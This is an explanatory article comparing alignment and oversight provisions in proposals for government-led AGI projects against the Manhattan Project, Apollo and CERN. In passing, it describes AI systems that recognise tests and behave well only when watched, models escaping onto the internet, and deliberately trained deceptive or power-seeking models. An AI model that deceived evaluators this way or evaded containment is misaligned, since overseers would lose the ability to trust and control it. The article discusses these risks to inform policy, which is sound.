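# Alignment provisions in proposals for a government-led AGI project

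## What an AGI project would be, and how its historical models handled danger

In a government-led AGI project, one or more governments direct the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or fund it and steer it through contracts. AGI means an AI system that matches or exceeds people across all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Since 2023, officials, commissions and researchers have called for such projects, usually citing as a precedent the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb; the Apollo program, which put people on the Moon; or CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The proposals differ widely in their provisions for the possibility that the system is dangerous.

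Definitions of AGI differ. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) defines it as a system that performs at human level or better in every cognitive domain, and superintelligence as a system that greatly surpasses the best people at every cognitive task. The paper treats the two as close, because a human-level system would have a computer's speed and memory, which would already make it superhuman in many areas, and it might go on to improve its own design. If that is right, a government that sets out to build AGI is probably also setting out to build something more capable than the people in charge of it.

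Levin and Maas also argued that an AGI effort would be comparable to the Manhattan Project if it had massive funding and strategic urgency. The work could be done in a desert laboratory, across many sites, or through secret support for private firms. But a crash project makes sense only once the theory is mature enough for engineers to work on many parts at once. In their example, the US government could have spent 40% of national output on the military uses of nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still have had no bomb by 1935, because nobody yet knew which sub-problems to fund.

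The precedents also fit badly on ownership. The US government started the atomic work and oversaw all of it, whereas private companies build today's leading AI systems. An opinion piece in Mint considers this the decisive difference. A government that wants an AGI project has to contract with these companies, take them over or compete with them, and its choice affects who has the authority to halt the work.

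### Why ordinary testing does not settle the matter

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or overseers intend, including in the difficult case where it is more capable than they are.

Carmakers can test brakes reliably because engineers know what a good stop looks like, brakes work the same way on the test track as on the road, and the company can recall the cars if a fault slips through. Each of these conditions is weaker for an AI system more capable than its overseers. The system may produce a plan, a proof or computer code that nobody on the team can check in full, so the testers can no longer reliably recognise a good result. It may also be able to recognise a test. Good behaviour could then mean either that the system is aligned or that it behaves well when it detects a test, and repeating the test would not show which. Finally, a recall is possible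 only if people can still switch the system off, and a system better than they are at planning and breaking into computers might prevent that.

A clean test record is therefore weaker evidence of safety for such a system than for a brake, though this doesn't show that the system would be dangerous. Before training or releasing the next system, a project would need a further argument, backed by evidence, that the step is safe enough. Engineers call a structured argument of this kind a safety case.

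### Four questions to put to a proposal

An alignment provision is anything in a proposal that reserves money, compute (the computing power that trains and runs AI systems), staff or authority for alignment, oversight or safety review. A reader can find most of these provisions by asking four questions. The table gives an invented example of a strong and a weak answer to each question.

| Question | Strong provision | Weak provision |
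|---|---|---|
| How much money or compute does it reserve for alignment? | A fifth of the project's compute goes to alignment research, and the director cannot move it elsewhere. | The project will invest in safety as appropriate. |
| What safety work does it mandate? | No training run above a stated size begins without a safety case that covers a list of named dangers. | Staff will follow best practice. |
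| Who has stop authority, the formal power to halt training or deployment? | A named board can halt a run by majority vote, and only that board can restart it. | The director will consult advisers if concerns arise. |
| Who carries out independent safety review? | Reviewers whom an outside body appoints and pays get full access to the system and publish their findings. | An internal team reports to the head of the project. |

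A good answer to one question does little to make up for a bad answer to another. If an alignment team with a fifth of the compute finds something alarming, somebody needs the power to act on it. A board with the power to stop a run needs people who will tell it the truth about the run. As with nuclear physics in 1932, money buys quick progress in alignment only where researchers have broken the problem into parts that many people can work on. If they have not, a large reserve for alignment could sit partly idle.

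In the fourth question, "independent" means that the reviewers do not answer to the people running the project. This requirement is the easiest part of the question to weaken. Fair tests of independence are who appoints the reviewers, who pays them and who may read what they write. The three precedents differ considerably on these points.

### The Manhattan Project: a calculation that nobody outside could check

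Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, puts US spending on the bomb at $1.83 billion up to the end of August 1945. Spending peaked in 1944 at about 0.4% of gross domestic product (GDP), and the whole programme cost about 0.75% of one year's GDP. A 2009 Congressional Research Service comparison, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, gives $2.2 billion for 1942 to 1946, against an original estimate of about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. Roughly two thirds of the money went into constructing plants. All the scientific work came to 8%, by Ord's count, and his breakdown has no separate line for safety. The project's most serious safety question cost very little to study, since it occupied a few theoretical physicists.

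In the summer of 1942, a small group led by Robert Oppenheimer met at Berkeley to discuss atomic bombs. Edward Teller, a member of the group, asked what an atomic explosion would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and at a high enough temperature two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy. If that energy heated the neighbouring air enough to make it react too, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* prints an interview with Hans Bethe, who was at the meeting and later headed the project's theoretical division. Oppenheimer took the worry to his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Bethe worked on the problem, found the reaction "incredibly unlikely", and soon persuaded Teller and Oppenheimer.

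Emil Konopinski then did a fuller calculation with Teller at Los Alamos. The detailed version that historians cite, report LA-602 by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, dates from August 1946, a year after the bombs fell on Japan. It compares the energy that nitrogen reactions would release each second at a given temperature with the energy that hot electrons would radiate away, most of which escapes because air is transparent to it. Ignition requires the reactions to release energy at least as fast as it is lost.

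Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei react, so the three physicists assumed a reaction rate near the highest that the size of the nuclei allowed, and a high energy yield for every reaction. Even under those assumptions, the burning air would lose more energy than it gained. The margin shrank at very high temperatures, which they found disquieting, but only bombs far larger than any then under consideration could heat enough air to those temperatures. They argued that even then the burning would stop, because hot electrons would give up still more energy to the light passing through them. They cautioned that the air could still conceivably burn in some less simple way, and they wanted more work on the subject because their argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

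This is a respectable safety case by present standards. It states its assumptions, which lean towards danger, includes a margin, and lists the unknowns. The physics was also right, and later calculations ruled out a fire in the atmosphere or the oceans altogether. The problem is who could use the safety case.

In Bethe's and Ord's accounts, the warning goes no further than Compton, who could have acted on it. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported a conversation in which Compton said that he would sooner have accepted Nazi rule than run a real risk of ending mankind, and that he had let the work proceed on the basis of a numerical estimate. Sources disagree about the number. Horgan gives odds of slightly less than one in three million, while Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* gives a limit of three in a million, about nine times as high. Bethe later wrote that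 Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that there had been no chance of such a disaster. He also told Horgan that Compton had never seen his calculations. If Buck's account is even roughly right, one administrator privately decided what probability of human extinction was acceptable, without having read the central analysis.

In a recording on Web of Stories, Teller says that Compton took the concern seriously enough to count it among the main reasons for giving the physicists a separate place to work. But this brought in no one from outside the project, and Ord notes that secrecy ruled out external review. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress who asked about the project, and in February 1944 congressional leaders gave it what amounted to a blank cheque while knowing almost nothing about it. In Germany, a related worry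 reached higher levels of government. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, recalled that Werner Heisenberg had given him no final answer on whether a chain reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler knew of the possibility and joked about it.

Ord doubts that the Americans managed the risk well enough, citing a later mistake. In 1954, weapon designers at Los Alamos expected the Castle Bravo test to yield five megatons. It yielded about three times that because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing. Ord argues that if they could make such an error with more knowledge and time, nobody could justify putting the chance of a serious error in the wartime calculation below 1%.

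The comparison is slightly unfair to the ignition calculation, which deliberately exaggerated the danger, whereas the Bravo figure was a best estimate. The calculation's conclusion might therefore have held despite an ordinary mistake in one quantity. But a bound on the known reactions does not cover a reaction nobody has thought of, and something close to that happened at Bravo. Ord suggests a "red team" ordered to make the strongest case against going ahead and a second group of physicists to work through the problem separately, both of which would have been inexpensive and possible under secrecy.

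So the Manhattan Project would have done tolerably on the second question, since very good people took the danger seriously and checked it at once, although no rule required it. Some people had the power to stop the project, but no stated condition obliged them to. The project would have failed on independent review, and not only in physics. In 1945 a group of its scientists argued against the immediate military use of the bomb in what is now known as the Franck Report. The report was top secret when submitted, according to CERN Courier, and the public could read it only years later. Compton and Oppenheimer, who had influence with the government, advised the opposite.

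### Apollo: an outside panel, after three deaths

Apollo cost $19.4 billion between fiscal years 1960 and 1973, according to the Congressional Research Service. In their peak years, Apollo and the Manhattan Project each took 0.4% of GDP, but Apollo took 2.2% of federal outlays, compared with 1.0% for the Manhattan Project. Apollo was also a public programme, and Congress knew what the money was for when it approved the funding.

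In January 1967 a fire in an Apollo spacecraft killed three astronauts during a rehearsal on the ground. Congress responded that August by creating the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel in *Public Law 90-67* (1967), NASA's authorization act for the following fiscal year. NASA's *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel (ASAP)* now lists the panel's duties as reviewing the safety studies and operations plans it receives, and advising both the head of NASA and Congress on hazards, the adequacy of safety standards and how management treats safety. Members visit NASA's centres and its contractors, and the panel publishes a report every year. It still exists half a century after Apollo ended, and had a public meeting scheduled for 31 August 2026.

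The panel's line to Congress is important because a NASA administrator who dislikes its advice can ignore it but cannot keep it from the people who vote on the budget. The other provisions are weaker. Under the current law, as published by FindLaw, the administrator appoints up to nine members, and up to four of them may be NASA employees. The panel gives advice and recommendations, according to NASA's *Charter of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel*, and cannot ground a rocket.

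NASA's critics thought that weakness had consequences. The panel existed when the shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986 and when Columbia did in 2003. After Challenger, a presidential commission described NASA's safety organisation as a "silent safety" system, short of staff, independence and authority. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board expected to find that NASA had fixed this, but found overconfident managers and the remnants of a once robust safety programme. The board and Congress also criticised the panel for its lack of influence, and all nine members and two consultants resigned, FlightGlobal reported. The panel's chair, Shirley McCarty, said this would leave NASA and Congress free to rethink its charter. The replacement panel had no current or former NASA employees and could set its own agenda, according to Flight International.

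The loss of two shuttles suggests that an advisory panel can do little against managers under pressure to fly, although any accidents its advice prevented would have left little trace. Even so, Apollo is the only one of the three precedents in which a legislature wrote outside review into law, which would have earned it a fair mark on the fourth question. Stop authority stayed inside NASA, which used it after the fire. No American astronaut flew again until October 1968.

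Apollo's danger differed in kind from the one at Los Alamos. After a capsule fire killed the crew, investigators found the cause and the programme continued with a better capsule. A project can learn from an accident only if someone is left to do the learning. The concern about AGI is that a bad enough failure might leave nobody, which makes it look more like Teller's worry that an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere than like the capsule fire.

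### CERN: a published argument before the machine started

CERN was founded in 1954 as part of the effort to rebuild European science after the Second World War. Its founders wanted to pool money and expertise for research that no single country could afford. According to Chatham House, the London policy institute, CERN's governing council makes decisions by simple majority, and each member state has one vote but two delegates, one representing the state and one representing its scientists.

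CERN's largest machine is the Large Hadron Collider, a ring that smashes protons and heavier nuclei together. Levin and Maas estimate that building it cost about $475 million a year for roughly ten years, and they put the full cost of operation at more than $1 billion a year. Share of national output is not a useful measure here, because many states split the bill and each one's part was tiny compared with what the United States spent on the atomic bomb or the Moon landing.

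The collider raised a concern similar to the atmosphere question, that its high-energy collisions might produce something that would consume the Earth, such as a microscopic black hole or a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that converts ordinary matter into more of itself. A study group of mostly physicists from outside CERN examined this and found no danger in its 2003 report. CERN published an updated review in 2008, before the first beams circulated that September, which also found no danger.

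The main argument for the collider's safety relied on observation. Particles from space, many with more energy than the collider can supply, have been striking the Earth, the Sun and other stars for billions of years without destroying them. Critics reasonably replied that whatever a cosmic ray creates tends to fly straight through the Earth, while something the collider creates might be slow enough to stay. The 2008 review addressed this with evidence from white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast-moving black hole. Astronomers have observed very old stars of both kinds.

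Most of the people who wrote the 2008 review worked at CERN, so it was not strictly independent. But CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, whose members come from outside the laboratory, examined and endorsed it, and a physics journal published it. The Los Alamos calculation had no comparable outside check, and Ord remarks that it received less external review than an ordinary academic paper. One can still object that particle physicists, inside or outside CERN, mostly wanted the collider to run, and that no independent regulator had to give permission.

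Of the three, CERN would have best answered the question about review, mainly because anyone could read and challenge its safety argument before the experiment began. It would also have had a clear answer on stop authority, because a council of states could refuse to proceed. The evidence it relied on would be hard to carry over to AGI. Cosmic rays had already produced similar collisions many times, but no natural record shows what happens when people build a system more capable than themselves.

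### Borrowing the name

The Manhattan Project became the organisational model for American "big science", according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010). Copying that model brings concentrated money, a single goal and strong managers, but also a project that no outsider can review. In 2024, a US congressional commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like" AGI program, naming it after a project that had no review body.

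The other two models, Apollo and CERN, gained the safety arrangements that made them look careful only years after they were founded. Congress funded the Moon landing in 1961 and created the safety panel six years later, after the fire. CERN was nearly fifty years old when the first collider review appeared. A proposal could therefore copy the founding design of either project and still lack these arrangements. Chatham House's list of what a "CERN for AI" would need included data centres, secure funding and access to companies' models, but not a published review of the new body's own riskiest experiments. European plans that use the CERN name could have the same gap, and only the wording of each plan can show whether they do.

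## Proposals since 2023 for joint laboratories whose purpose is safety

In the months after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, several people proposed a joint laboratory because they thought AI was becoming dangerous. Some wanted an institute that would study the systems companies build, while others wanted a laboratory that would build AGI itself, usually with governments forbidding anyone else to try.

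The job of an alignment provision depends on whether the joint laboratory builds AGI itself. An institute that builds nothing can spend its whole budget on safety, so no share needs protecting. However, it may lack access to the companies' systems, and the companies have no duty to act on its findings. In a laboratory that builds AGI, alignment researchers compete for computers with the people making the system more capable, and the dangerous system is on site. The provision therefore has to prevent the director from diverting alignment's share of resources and give someone the power to halt a training run.

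### An institute that studies other people's systems

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described four international bodies that could help govern the technology. One of them, the AI Safety Project, would do only research and would resemble CERN or ITER, the international fusion reactor in France. It would bring leading researchers together, supply them with engineers and a great deal of compute, and obtain access to advanced models through agreements with the companies that develop them. The researchers would study how to measure alignment and dangerous abilities, train models in ways that reduce the risks, and release them safely.

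The argument for joint funding is that safety research is a public good. Everyone benefits from it, including those who contribute nothing, so each company and country may spend too little on it. Because perceptions of the risk differ around the world, Ho and colleagues expected the US and British governments to lead at first, along with AI companies and civil society groups. Membership would widen later so that developers elsewhere would recognise the results. Unlike CERN, the project would not have to be intergovernmental.

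The project would have a clear safety mandate but no authority to make anyone else stop training, so a company could read an alarming result and continue. The paper assigns standard-setting, and possibly compliance monitoring, to a separate Advanced AI Governance Organization. The project's researchers could independently review the companies' models, but only while the companies gave them access.

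### Building dangerous models on purpose

Samuel Hammond proposed a US government project that would study AI companies' models and train stronger ones, first in Politico's *We need a Manhattan Project for AI safety* in May 2023 and in more detail a week later in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). The government would compel OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to join a public-private venture under officials at the Department of Energy or another civilian agency. The companies would disclose their plans in confidence, agree on safety protocols and collaborate on alignment research. The government would also build air-gapped data centres, with no connection to outside networks, so that a model could not escape onto the internet.

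Hammond sorted research into three tiers, modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories:

- Green work, which covers nearly all existing products, could continue as before.
- Orange work includes training a model somewhat stronger than GPT-4. The company would have to disclose its plans, accept safety tests and external audits, and keep the model's weights private. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can copy it.
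- Red work, the largest and riskiest training runs, could take place only in the secure government data centres.

The amount of compute could serve as a rough boundary between tiers, and officials would lower that boundary if someone found a more efficient way to train models.

Hammond wanted the government to train models well beyond what companies could profitably build, including some it had reason to think dangerous, to learn what such models can do years before they reach the market. He did not want to slow AI down. Researchers would look for deception and power-seeking, and would train some models to behave badly. He conceded that this might produce a superintelligence, but preferred to take that risk in a lab where staff might "catch an unfriendly AI in the act".

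He also wanted the data centres to support interpretability, the study of how a model's inner workings produce its behaviour. OpenAI had recently used GPT-4 to write an explanation for every neuron in GPT-2, a much older model, but only about 1,000 of the 307,200 explanations accounted for at least 80% of what the neuron did. More interpretable models tend to perform worse, so companies have little commercial reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars training them.

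This is a substantial safety mandate, and the air gap would make a model easier to contain and switch off. But the plan provides the least independent review for the most dangerous work. Outside auditors would examine Orange work, while Red work would be supervised by officials whose own government owned the data centres and paid for the runs. Hammond thought the project might find good reasons to shut everything down, but in his follow-up he does not say who would make that decision. He did want independent alignment organisations to have significant input into the research, or even to run it, which would bring expert critics into the project but also make them insiders.

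### One laboratory and a ban on the rest

Ian Hogarth, an investor in more than 50 AI start-ups, had published *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (2023) in the Financial Times a month before Hammond's essay. As Longreads (2023) summarised it, he urged companies to invest more in alignment research, to cooperate and to accept some government oversight. He also described a more drastic arrangement, which he called the island. Building "God-like" AI would be legal only inside a sealed, highly secure facility, and a system could leave for commercial use only once it was provably safe. This would make alignment a condition of release and give the people who judge the proof more power than those who set the budget.

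*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, published by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis in October 2023, proposes an international institution that would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. States would join by treaty and order cloud-computing companies to refuse any training run above a set size, which the paper suggests should be 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Members would later track advanced chips and withhold them, their designs and the equipment to make them from countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Narrow systems for tasks such as medical imaging or fraud detection would still be allowed.

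Work in the laboratory would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4. Researchers would first try to build an equally capable system that is provably safe, with workings people can understand and limits they know in advance. If they succeeded, they would slowly make it more capable. If not, MAGIC would stop building until new evidence or a breakthrough justified a restart.

As written, this stop rule is very strict, because work halts unless someone proves safety. But Hausenloy and colleagues do not say who would judge the proof, and they acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence for safer designs. The laboratory might therefore halt at its first stage for years. Member states that had joined for a share of the scientific and economic benefits would then have a strong reason to accept a weaker proof.

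The security rules make this more worrying. Scientists would work in separate compartments under lifestyle monitoring, and could go to prison for disclosing classified information. The paper cites the Manhattan Project, which had about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that such secrecy can hold. But that secrecy also prevented outsiders from checking the project's atmospheric ignition calculation. The paper mentions an outside auditing body only as a possible complement to MAGIC.

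*Taking control* (2023) proposes the same design together with a global cap on compute, and gives the main reason for combining them: if nobody else may build systems above the cap, the laboratory can study how to control them without having to race. The paper also promises democratic oversight, but because it calls for closed facilities and security clearances, this would be possible only if some elected representatives, or people they appoint, had clearances too.

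Andrea Miotti, one of MAGIC's three designers, returned to the idea in 2024 with *A Narrow Path*, a plan meant to deal with extinction risk for at least 20 years. Like MAGIC, it includes a joint laboratory, here called GUARD, and a ban on competitors. It would also forbid AI systems from improving other AI systems. Readers of the announcement on an online forum thought this rule too onerous. The plan's supporters replied that it covers only systems "found" by mathematical optimisation, but a reader pointed out that this seems to include ChatGPT and almost every other useful AI system.

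Under the plan, a developer or its compute supplier can be called upon to shut down a model in an emergency. One reader objected that these companies might be slow to act because a shutdown would cost them a lot of money, and suggested that the regulator control the shutdown instead. The reader guessed that the plan intends this eventually, once chips have built-in controls. The interim arrangement is still weak because it relies on the companies with the most to lose from a shutdown.

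### Security first, then safety, then scale

Miles Brundage co-wrote *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. In late 2024, after leaving OpenAI, he argued for a "CERN for AI", a laboratory that would build the most capable systems itself. It is hard to tell a project's purpose from this name alone. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* starts from Europe's economic weaknesses, and *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) proposes that mid-sized economies pool their computers to build competitive models.

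Brundage's *My recent lecture at Berkeley* set out four overlapping steps. Companies and countries would first design and build chips and data centres so secure that nobody could remove a model's weights without a highly visible series of decisions involving many people. They would then pool their safety research and agree on a plan for further scaling. Only then would they combine compute, engineers and algorithmic secrets to take AI well beyond human level. Finally, they would distribute the benefits, mostly through weaker versions of the system.

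The second step contains most of the alignment provisions. Companies would try to find dangerous behaviour in each other's models. They would also run large numbers of AI systems as safety researchers under human supervision. The rule in *A Narrow Path* against AI improving AI might well forbid this. Scientists around the world could examine the most capable models on site or through specially designed connections. The partners would also merge their scaling policies into one and decide what the safety case for each further step must contain.

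Brundage wanted a public discussion of how much risk is acceptable, for example a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe to reach the next level of capability. If Pearl Buck's account is right, Arthur Compton settled on a number of this sort in private in 1942. A published threshold would be a great improvement if someone could estimate the risk that precisely.

If the laboratory could not meet the agreed threshold in time, it could slow down while its engineers worked on useful applications. Brundage admitted that the strength of outside developers would limit how long the slowdown could last. He also expected compute to move from automated safety research to capability research and training once the third step began. The alignment share would then shrink as the systems became more dangerous. A fixed minimum would prevent that, but his plan does not include one.

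Independent review would also become harder over time. Rival companies make good critics of each other's models, but after a merger they would share an interest in the result. Brundage's safeguards for that stage include outside scientists, strong whistleblower protection, the removal of leaders where necessary, and approval from a wider group for the highest-stakes decisions. He suggested choosing some decision-makers at random, partly because a country with a secret AI project might otherwise vote for delay to catch up.

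### The satellite model

In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the research organisation Forethought took its model from the international body that built the first global satellite communications network. According to the paper, the United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964 and achieved global coverage five years later. The US began with 60.1% of the votes, and its share could not fall below 50.5%. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed a further 12.5% from other members, so at least some European members had to agree. For some of these decisions, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days of deadlock, which was the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

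Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty for such a project. The US would hold 52% of the equity, and eight other founding members (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would hold 15% between them. The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI and eventually superintelligence. Members would need the project's approval for any other training run above 10²⁷ operations, a limit a thousand times higher than the one suggested for MAGIC.

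Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the US could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model and what limits to place on the values it learns, would need two thirds of the votes. If every share carried a vote, the nine founders would together hold 67%, just enough to pass a major decision. The plan's summary also requires two thirds of the founding members to agree, but the draft treaty does not. Under the draft treaty, the US could in principle win a major vote with later members' support even if every other founder opposed it.

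Pausing a training run is not on the treaty's list of major decisions, so formal authority to stop one would probably rest with the US. The other founders would have a physical means of stopping the project. Half of the data centres would be outside the US, and all of them would have kill switches accessible to the leaders of every founding member. If the technology allowed, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them. Forethought included these measures to keep the US from seizing the system, but they could also halt a dangerous run. How well they would do so depends on whether one government may use the switch alone, which the plan does not specify.

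The treaty describes the safety work in less detail than the voting. It requires extensive tests to minimise the risk of losing control of a model. It also requires a responsible scaling policy (rules that tie each increase in capability to safety measures), which members would adopt by a two-thirds vote. It does not appoint anyone to carry out the tests or check them. Intelsat's history is little help here, because its members needed rules for budgets, contracts and launches, and a failed satellite did not threaten them all.

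Forethought's proposal would also speed up AI at first. The project would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, to gain a decisive lead. It would then use that lead to slow down at crucial points, when a pause of even a few months could be hugely valuable. In 2025, others took up models of racing, which are relevant to whether such a lead would last.

### Money and membership

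| Proposal | Money or compute | Who would take part |
|---|---|---|
| Hammond | "Several billion dollars" | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, under a US civilian agency |
| AI Safety Project, Ho and colleagues | No figure | At first probably the US and British governments, AI companies and civil society groups |
| MAGIC, Hausenloy and colleagues | No figure | Any state that signs the treaty, with only selected experts in the sensitive research |
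| CERN for AI, Brundage | No budget; in one example, companies commit 1% of their compute, then 3% | The US and close allies first, then ideally every country, including China |
| Intelsat for AGI, Forethought | No total; training runs perhaps 3 or 10 times larger than otherwise | Nine founding states; other countries and large companies can buy in |

Hammond arrived at his figure by comparing an upper estimate of $200 million for training GPT-4 with the Manhattan Project's $24 billion in today's money. Training costs have risen since then, and Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Several billion dollars would cover less than 1% of that. MAGIC, Brundage's plan and Forethought's draft treaty do not reserve a fixed share of money or compute for alignment. Each relies on the project's overall purpose to keep safety funded, and that purpose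 could weaken once the laboratory has a valuable system to improve.

### Researchers, access and leaks

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a research institute might draw safety researchers away from the companies whose models need study. Researchers may do their best work beside the people who build the systems, and a company that loses them has less expertise. They suggest dual appointments, so that company researchers could also work for the institute or advise it. This would keep the researchers close to the models but make the institute somewhat less independent, since some of its reviewers would work for the companies they review.

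Brundage considers the present arrangement wasteful because the best safety engineer in the world helps only one project, which may not have the most advanced model. A joint laboratory that builds models itself would mostly avoid this problem, because its researchers and models would be in the same place. However, Hausenloy and colleagues concede that many separate groups would probably make faster progress in safety research than a single centre. Their alternative is a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, but such a network would be harder to secure.

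Access is the more serious difficulty for an institute that builds no models of its own. Companies regard their weights and training methods as their most valuable secrets and may refuse to share them. Ho and colleagues reply that much of the work does not require them, since researchers can develop tests and search for dangerous behaviour through ordinary online access to a model. Interpretability research does require weights, they say, but often those of an older model will do. Older models are a poor substitute, however, when the danger is that a model can recognise a test. If only the newest models do that well, studying older ones will not reveal the problem.

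Hammond proposed compelling companies to give access to their models, which would work for companies under US law. Another option is to embed independent evaluators inside the leading AI laboratories, which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called for, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. These evaluators could see the newest systems without a new institute having to obtain copies.

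A shared laboratory might spread the abilities it is meant to contain. Visiting researchers could copy a model's weights, train an imitation on its answers or learn how to reproduce it. Even successful safety research could do harm if it leaked. For example, a method that lets a smaller, better understood model match a larger one could also make the largest models far more powerful. Hausenloy and colleagues, who give this example, would therefore vet MAGIC's research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries.

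Brundage would divide the algorithmic secrets among different groups, so that one leaker could reveal only a part. But he worries that too much division would make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project. Every plan for a secure laboratory faces this conflict, because security measures that keep out thieves also keep out reviewers. Giving a few outside reviewers full clearance would reduce the problem, at some risk of leaks.

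### Inspectors instead of a laboratory

Some people who are as worried about AI as the supporters of a joint laboratory consider it a distraction, because they think the world lacks enforcement and political will more than it lacks research. They argue that any laboratory governments might realistically found would start two or three generations behind the companies, and nobody would have to act on its findings. To make a real difference, a laboratory would have to absorb the leading companies while everyone else paused. Those companies are unlikely to agree to a merger, and governments strong enough to force one could simply forbid the dangerous work instead.

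On this view, states should first agree on red lines that no developer may cross, and then create an inspection agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The red lines could build on a commitment that leading companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) also puts restriction first, with a draft agreement that would halt dangerous advances until development can proceed safely. A 2026 plan by the *AI 2027* forecasters relies on a joint US-China regulatory regime, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. One of the forecasters, Thomas Larsen, told Axios (2026) that development should take many years,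 "maybe a decade or so".

The argument is strong against an institute that only does research, because it would have no power over a company that ignored it. The argument is weaker against MAGIC, which already includes a ban and would need inspectors to enforce it. The dispute over MAGIC is whether states would ever agree, a question Hausenloy and colleagues explicitly set aside.

An inspection agency would also face technical and political problems. Inspectors can count chips and measure training runs, but a fixed limit on compute allows more capable models as training methods improve. Judging a model's safety directly requires tests that researchers have yet to develop, and that research needs funding. Agreement on inspection is also hard to reach. Ho and colleagues point out that negotiators struggled over it for the Chemical Weapons Convention and failed for the Biological Weapons Convention.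 The IAEA, which inspects nuclear facilities, opened in 1957, eleven years before states began to sign the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

The Baruch Plan, a 1946 United States proposal for international control of atomic energy, failed. Brundage accepts that a joint AI laboratory might fail too, but sees two differences that could help. AI began in private companies, and the supply chain for advanced chips is unusually narrow. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes one essential machine, which costs about $100 million. This narrow supply chain would help an inspection agency at least as much as a laboratory.

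The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) describes a joint laboratory and a separate agency. The laboratory would host all the largest training runs. The agency would let a country accumulate large amounts of compute only if it made a verifiable commitment to safe practices. It would also supervise the release of the laboratory's models, giving the project a reviewer outside its own management.

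## The American calls of 2024 for a government AGI project

The joint laboratories proposed in 2023 were mostly a response to the dangers of AI, while the main American calls for a government project in 2024 aimed to reach AGI before China. In June Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast such a project and wrote at length about alignment, but drafted no rules for it. In November a commission that advises Congress recommended contracts, funding and priority supplies for an AGI programme. The recommendation does not mention alignment.

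### Why Aschenbrenner expected a government project

Aschenbrenner spent a year at OpenAI working with its Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. He then published *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays on superintelligence, which he expected by 2030. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he forecast "some form of government AGI project" in the United States by 2027 or 2028.

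He expected officials to change their minds quickly once AI's effects became hard to ignore. He predicted that AI would bring large technology companies more than $100 billion a year by about 2025 or 2026, and that AI agents would start to widely automate software engineering and other mental work by 2027 or 2028. He also expected a scare at some point, such as a model helping a novice make a biological weapon or investigators finding that China had infiltrated the leading American laboratories. He compared this to early 2020, when few people took covid seriously, but within weeks the country shut down and Congress appropriated more than 10% of GDP.

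He also expected the government to be late and clumsy, as it was with the atomic bomb. After Albert Einstein's letter to the president in 1939, officials gave the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000 for his research. The British government concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee in charge ignored its report for months. The full-scale effort began only that December.

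The government might deal with AI companies as the Pentagon deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps through a joint venture with the laboratories and cloud-computing companies. The project would then not have to employ the researchers directly. The laboratories would agree to merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are Aschenbrenner's). Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and electricity, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

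Aschenbrenner describes himself as a believer in the private sector, but he thought AI companies could not handle superintelligence. He argued that they could not protect a model's weights from Chinese spies without help from American intelligence agencies, and that competition would tempt them to neglect safety. He also did not want a chief executive to have sole command of something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. He trusted courts, the constitution and generals who refuse illegal orders more than the special governance structures of AI companies, which he said had collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He was probably referring to OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and had to take him back within days.

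This is a fairly good argument for public control but a weaker one for expecting better alignment decisions. Courts and generals can restrain a person who abuses power, but they have no special skill in judging whether a model is deceiving its developers. The decision that seems to worry Aschenbrenner most requires that kind of judgment. He imagines a year in which the situation changes every week. The alignment measurements look ambiguous, and someone proposes delaying the next training run by three months. Then intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He thinks regulation would be too slow and only a serious chain of command could make the decision, though he admits he is not confident a government project would make it well.

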